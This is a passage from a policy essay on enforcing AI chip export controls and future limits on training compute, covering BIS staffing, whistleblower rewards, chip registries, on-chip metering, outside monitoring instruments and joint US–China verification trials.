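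The 290 agents and 23 support staff would cost nearly $152 million. At Grunewald's price, the same money would pay for a year of audits on about 60 million chips. Private auditors can't make arrests or bring charges, though, so BIS would still need agents to follow up on their findings.

More staff would not help if officials didn't act on what the staff found. The Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025, according to MeriTalk, but did not blacklist Megaspeed until 18 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that several other departments supported the move and that the decision was up to Commerce.

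BIS could also lose or misuse the staff it has. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left Commerce over 18 months. The Atlantic reported that three or four BIS agents at a time worked on Lutnick's personal security detail. Commerce cited credible threats against him. The department's inspector general began reviewing BIS's oversight of advanced chips in November. Congress could reasonably make some of the new money conditional on BIS keeping agents on export cases and publishing how many chip inspections it makes.

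### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that the government collects because of their tips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) explains that BIS would run the scheme, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crimes, and that informants could stay anonymous. For a $252 million fine, the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million, which the government would owe only after collecting the fine.

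Paying informants a share of the fine suits smuggling cases because large schemes need brokers, drivers and warehouse staff, any of whom might report the scheme for a few million dollars. It would work less well against a shell company with no assets to seize, because informants would get nothing from an unpaid fine, though a minimum payment would help.

Nobody would fine a government for running a secret data centre, so a restraint regime would have to offer whistleblowers fixed rewards rather than a share of a fine, and probably a safe place to live. The rewards could still have a large effect. On a secret project with 50 people, a reward that doubled each person's yearly chance of reporting it from 1% to 2% would raise the chance of at least one report in a year from 39% to 64%.

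### The problem of chips already sold

A law that requires a security feature on new chips does nothing about the old ones. How much this matters depends on how fast the stock is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continued and nobody retired any chips, the total stock would soon grow at about the same rate. The 20 million H100e of late 2025 would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. Suppose every chip sold after that had the new feature:

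| End of year | World stock (millions of H100e) | Without the feature (millions) | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 2027 | 125 | 50 | 40% |
| 2028 | 310 | 50 | 16% |
| 2029 | 780 | 50 | 6% |

The share of chips without the feature falls quickly, which helps a regulator who wants to monitor most of the world's computing power. But their number stays at 50 million, and the number matters more than the share for a training limit.

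Old chips will take years to wear out. At this rate of growth, 60% of the chips in use when the rule takes effect will be less than a year old. If every owner retired chips at exactly five years, that 60% would still be running four years later. Retired chips might also be sold to smaller buyers instead of being destroyed. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, the share without the feature would still be 30% after three years.

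A later deadline would therefore leave more chips without the feature. Rehman notes that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 46 million H100e would be added without the feature in those extra six months. About 8 million of those would be outside the United States and China if chips are distributed as they have been so far. Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, if it decides to require them at all.

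The problem is smaller for location checks, because willing owners can add them to chips they already have by updating the firmware. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of generalist engineers took a few weeks to build the demonstration that located an H100.

The more ambitious forms of metering and licensing need new circuits, which firmware can't add. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that enough of the world's chips would have it four years after that. If the firms started at the beginning of 2027, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

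If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up less than 3% of it after four years. But on the faster schedule, about 200 million H100e without meters would already exist when the first metered chips came out. On the slower schedule, the same growth rate would produce nearly 2 billion, which seems implausible given the power and factory space they would need. Even a small fraction of that would leave inspectors with a very large number of chips to monitor by other means or switch off.

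### Instruments outside the chip, and joint trials

Research on instruments that work outside the chip, such as power meters and traffic recorders, could produce usable tools sooner, because a government could install them in data centres with old hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, describes a scheme that would need only simple verification devices inside data centres and a separate, jointly verified data centre similar to the guarded cluster that Baker and colleagues propose. Both would take work, but governments would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

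Barnett suggests that governments direct their own laboratories to work on monitoring, fund universities and companies to do so, or require chipmakers to develop it. He wants methods that could withstand attacks by a state, which today's prototypes are far from doing. In his testimony on BIS's budget request, Kessler accounts for about $211 million of the $215 million increase and doesn't mention research on monitoring. BIS is not a research agency, so the money might sensibly come from elsewhere.

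Governments could usefully pay people to try to defeat monitoring tools as well as to build them. Kimpson and colleagues tested their power-based detector on a simulated data centre, against disguises they had invented themselves. A better test would use a real data centre and an independent team that earns a bonus for hiding a training run. Governments would learn a lot from a few such tests about whether to rely on the method.

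The United States and China could eventually run such tests together. Each could provide a small cluster of older chips running a model that anyone can download, so neither would reveal much of value. Chinese engineers would try to hide a training run from American monitors, and then the two sides would swap roles. Each would learn how its own instruments fail and, more importantly, would see the other side's results firsthand. The cost is hard to estimate, but a few hundred old chips and some engineers should be cheap by the standards of defence research.

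The main risk of a joint trial is that each side would also learn how to cheat, which is a good reason to start with instruments that are not yet in use and fix them after the trial. Politicians may find a trial harder to accept than engineers would, since the United States has spent four years trying to keep these chips from China.

Barnett proposes an easier first step, in which the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how their systems are progressing. Satellites can already find most of the largest sites, so the lists would reveal little. Exchanging them would also give each side early practice at checking the other's declarations.

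### Who pays, and who gets watched

The chip industry argues that security rules would drive customers to its competitors. *Townhall's Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, compares the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. It warns that the same could happen with AI chips, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

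The satellite case is a good warning about rules that make a product hard to buy, but a weaker argument against a registry or an audit, which need not delay sales and would cost a few dollars per chip. Huawei's growth isn't good evidence against a registry or an audit either, because it happened in China, where Washington and Beijing both limit purchases of Nvidia's best chips. Still, foreign customers' distrust of chips that send information to Washington will matter more as Huawei's chips improve.

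Concern about state power is harder to answer. With a registry, the government would know which companies, universities and foreign states are building up computing power. Officials could leak that information to a favoured company or use it to pressure an unfriendly one. Chips that need a licence to run would also let officials shut a customer down. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that industry strongly resisted past proposals for kill switches because of cost, reliability and lost sales.

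Governments can reduce these risks by collecting less data. A registry could leave out clusters below 16 H100e, as the draft agreement does, which would exclude nearly all private individuals. It needs to record who owns the chips but not what they run. Congress could also require officials to log every search and make it a crime to use the records for anything except export controls or a treaty. None of this would fully protect a foreign company from a hostile administration. That is a reason to keep off-switches out of commercial chips until somebody works out who should control them, while continuing to research how to make them secure.

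Smaller systems can also be abused or neglected. According to the Atlantic Council article, whose author works for a risk-compliance company, location checks would send BIS millions of data points a day. If BIS has nobody to review them, it will have paid for surveillance that doesn't lead to enforcement.

### If governments never want restraint

Some of this spending may be wasted, because governments may never decide to limit AI training. The measures that help prevent smuggling would still be useful, because the United States already wants to keep advanced chips out of China. It would want a registry, auditors and informants for that purpose even without limits on training. People who oppose the export controls will see less value in enforcing them.

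The objection is stronger against research on monitoring, which has fewer other uses. Suppose governments spent $50 million a year on it for eight years, or $400 million in total, with a 5% chance of ever needing it. Monitoring saves money under a restraint regime because chips that inspectors can verify don't have to be switched off. At about $20,000 per H100e, 1% of a stock of 20 million is worth $4 billion, and a 5% chance of saving that is worth $200 million. The research would therefore break even if it raised the share of chips that inspectors could verify by two percentage points. These figures are illustrative, and a larger stock would make the case stronger. They exclude the value of avoiding a dangerous model, so even someone who thinks that danger is small could support the spending.

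The registry should come first because it is cheap and delay would harm it most. If a company buys chips in 2026, then dissolves and leaves no accounts, nobody can record the purchase later, whereas researchers can make up for a slow start on power meters. Export audits and whistleblower rewards also carry little risk, since BIS could end the audits if they found nothing, and rewards cost very little unless they bring in useful tips.

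More BIS staff and location checks are good investments if both are funded at the same time. Staff are needed to investigate the alarms that location checks produce, and without the checks they would have little information for choosing which of thousands of sites to visit. Research on outside instruments should also start at the same time, since it takes longest to show results. Joint trials could follow once there is something worth testing.

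Of these options, governments could most easily regret putting off-switches in every new chip. The switches would take years to spread, would not affect older chips, and could do serious harm if the wrong people controlled them. But chips take years to design, so a government that waits for a crisis before funding the research will not have the option in time.
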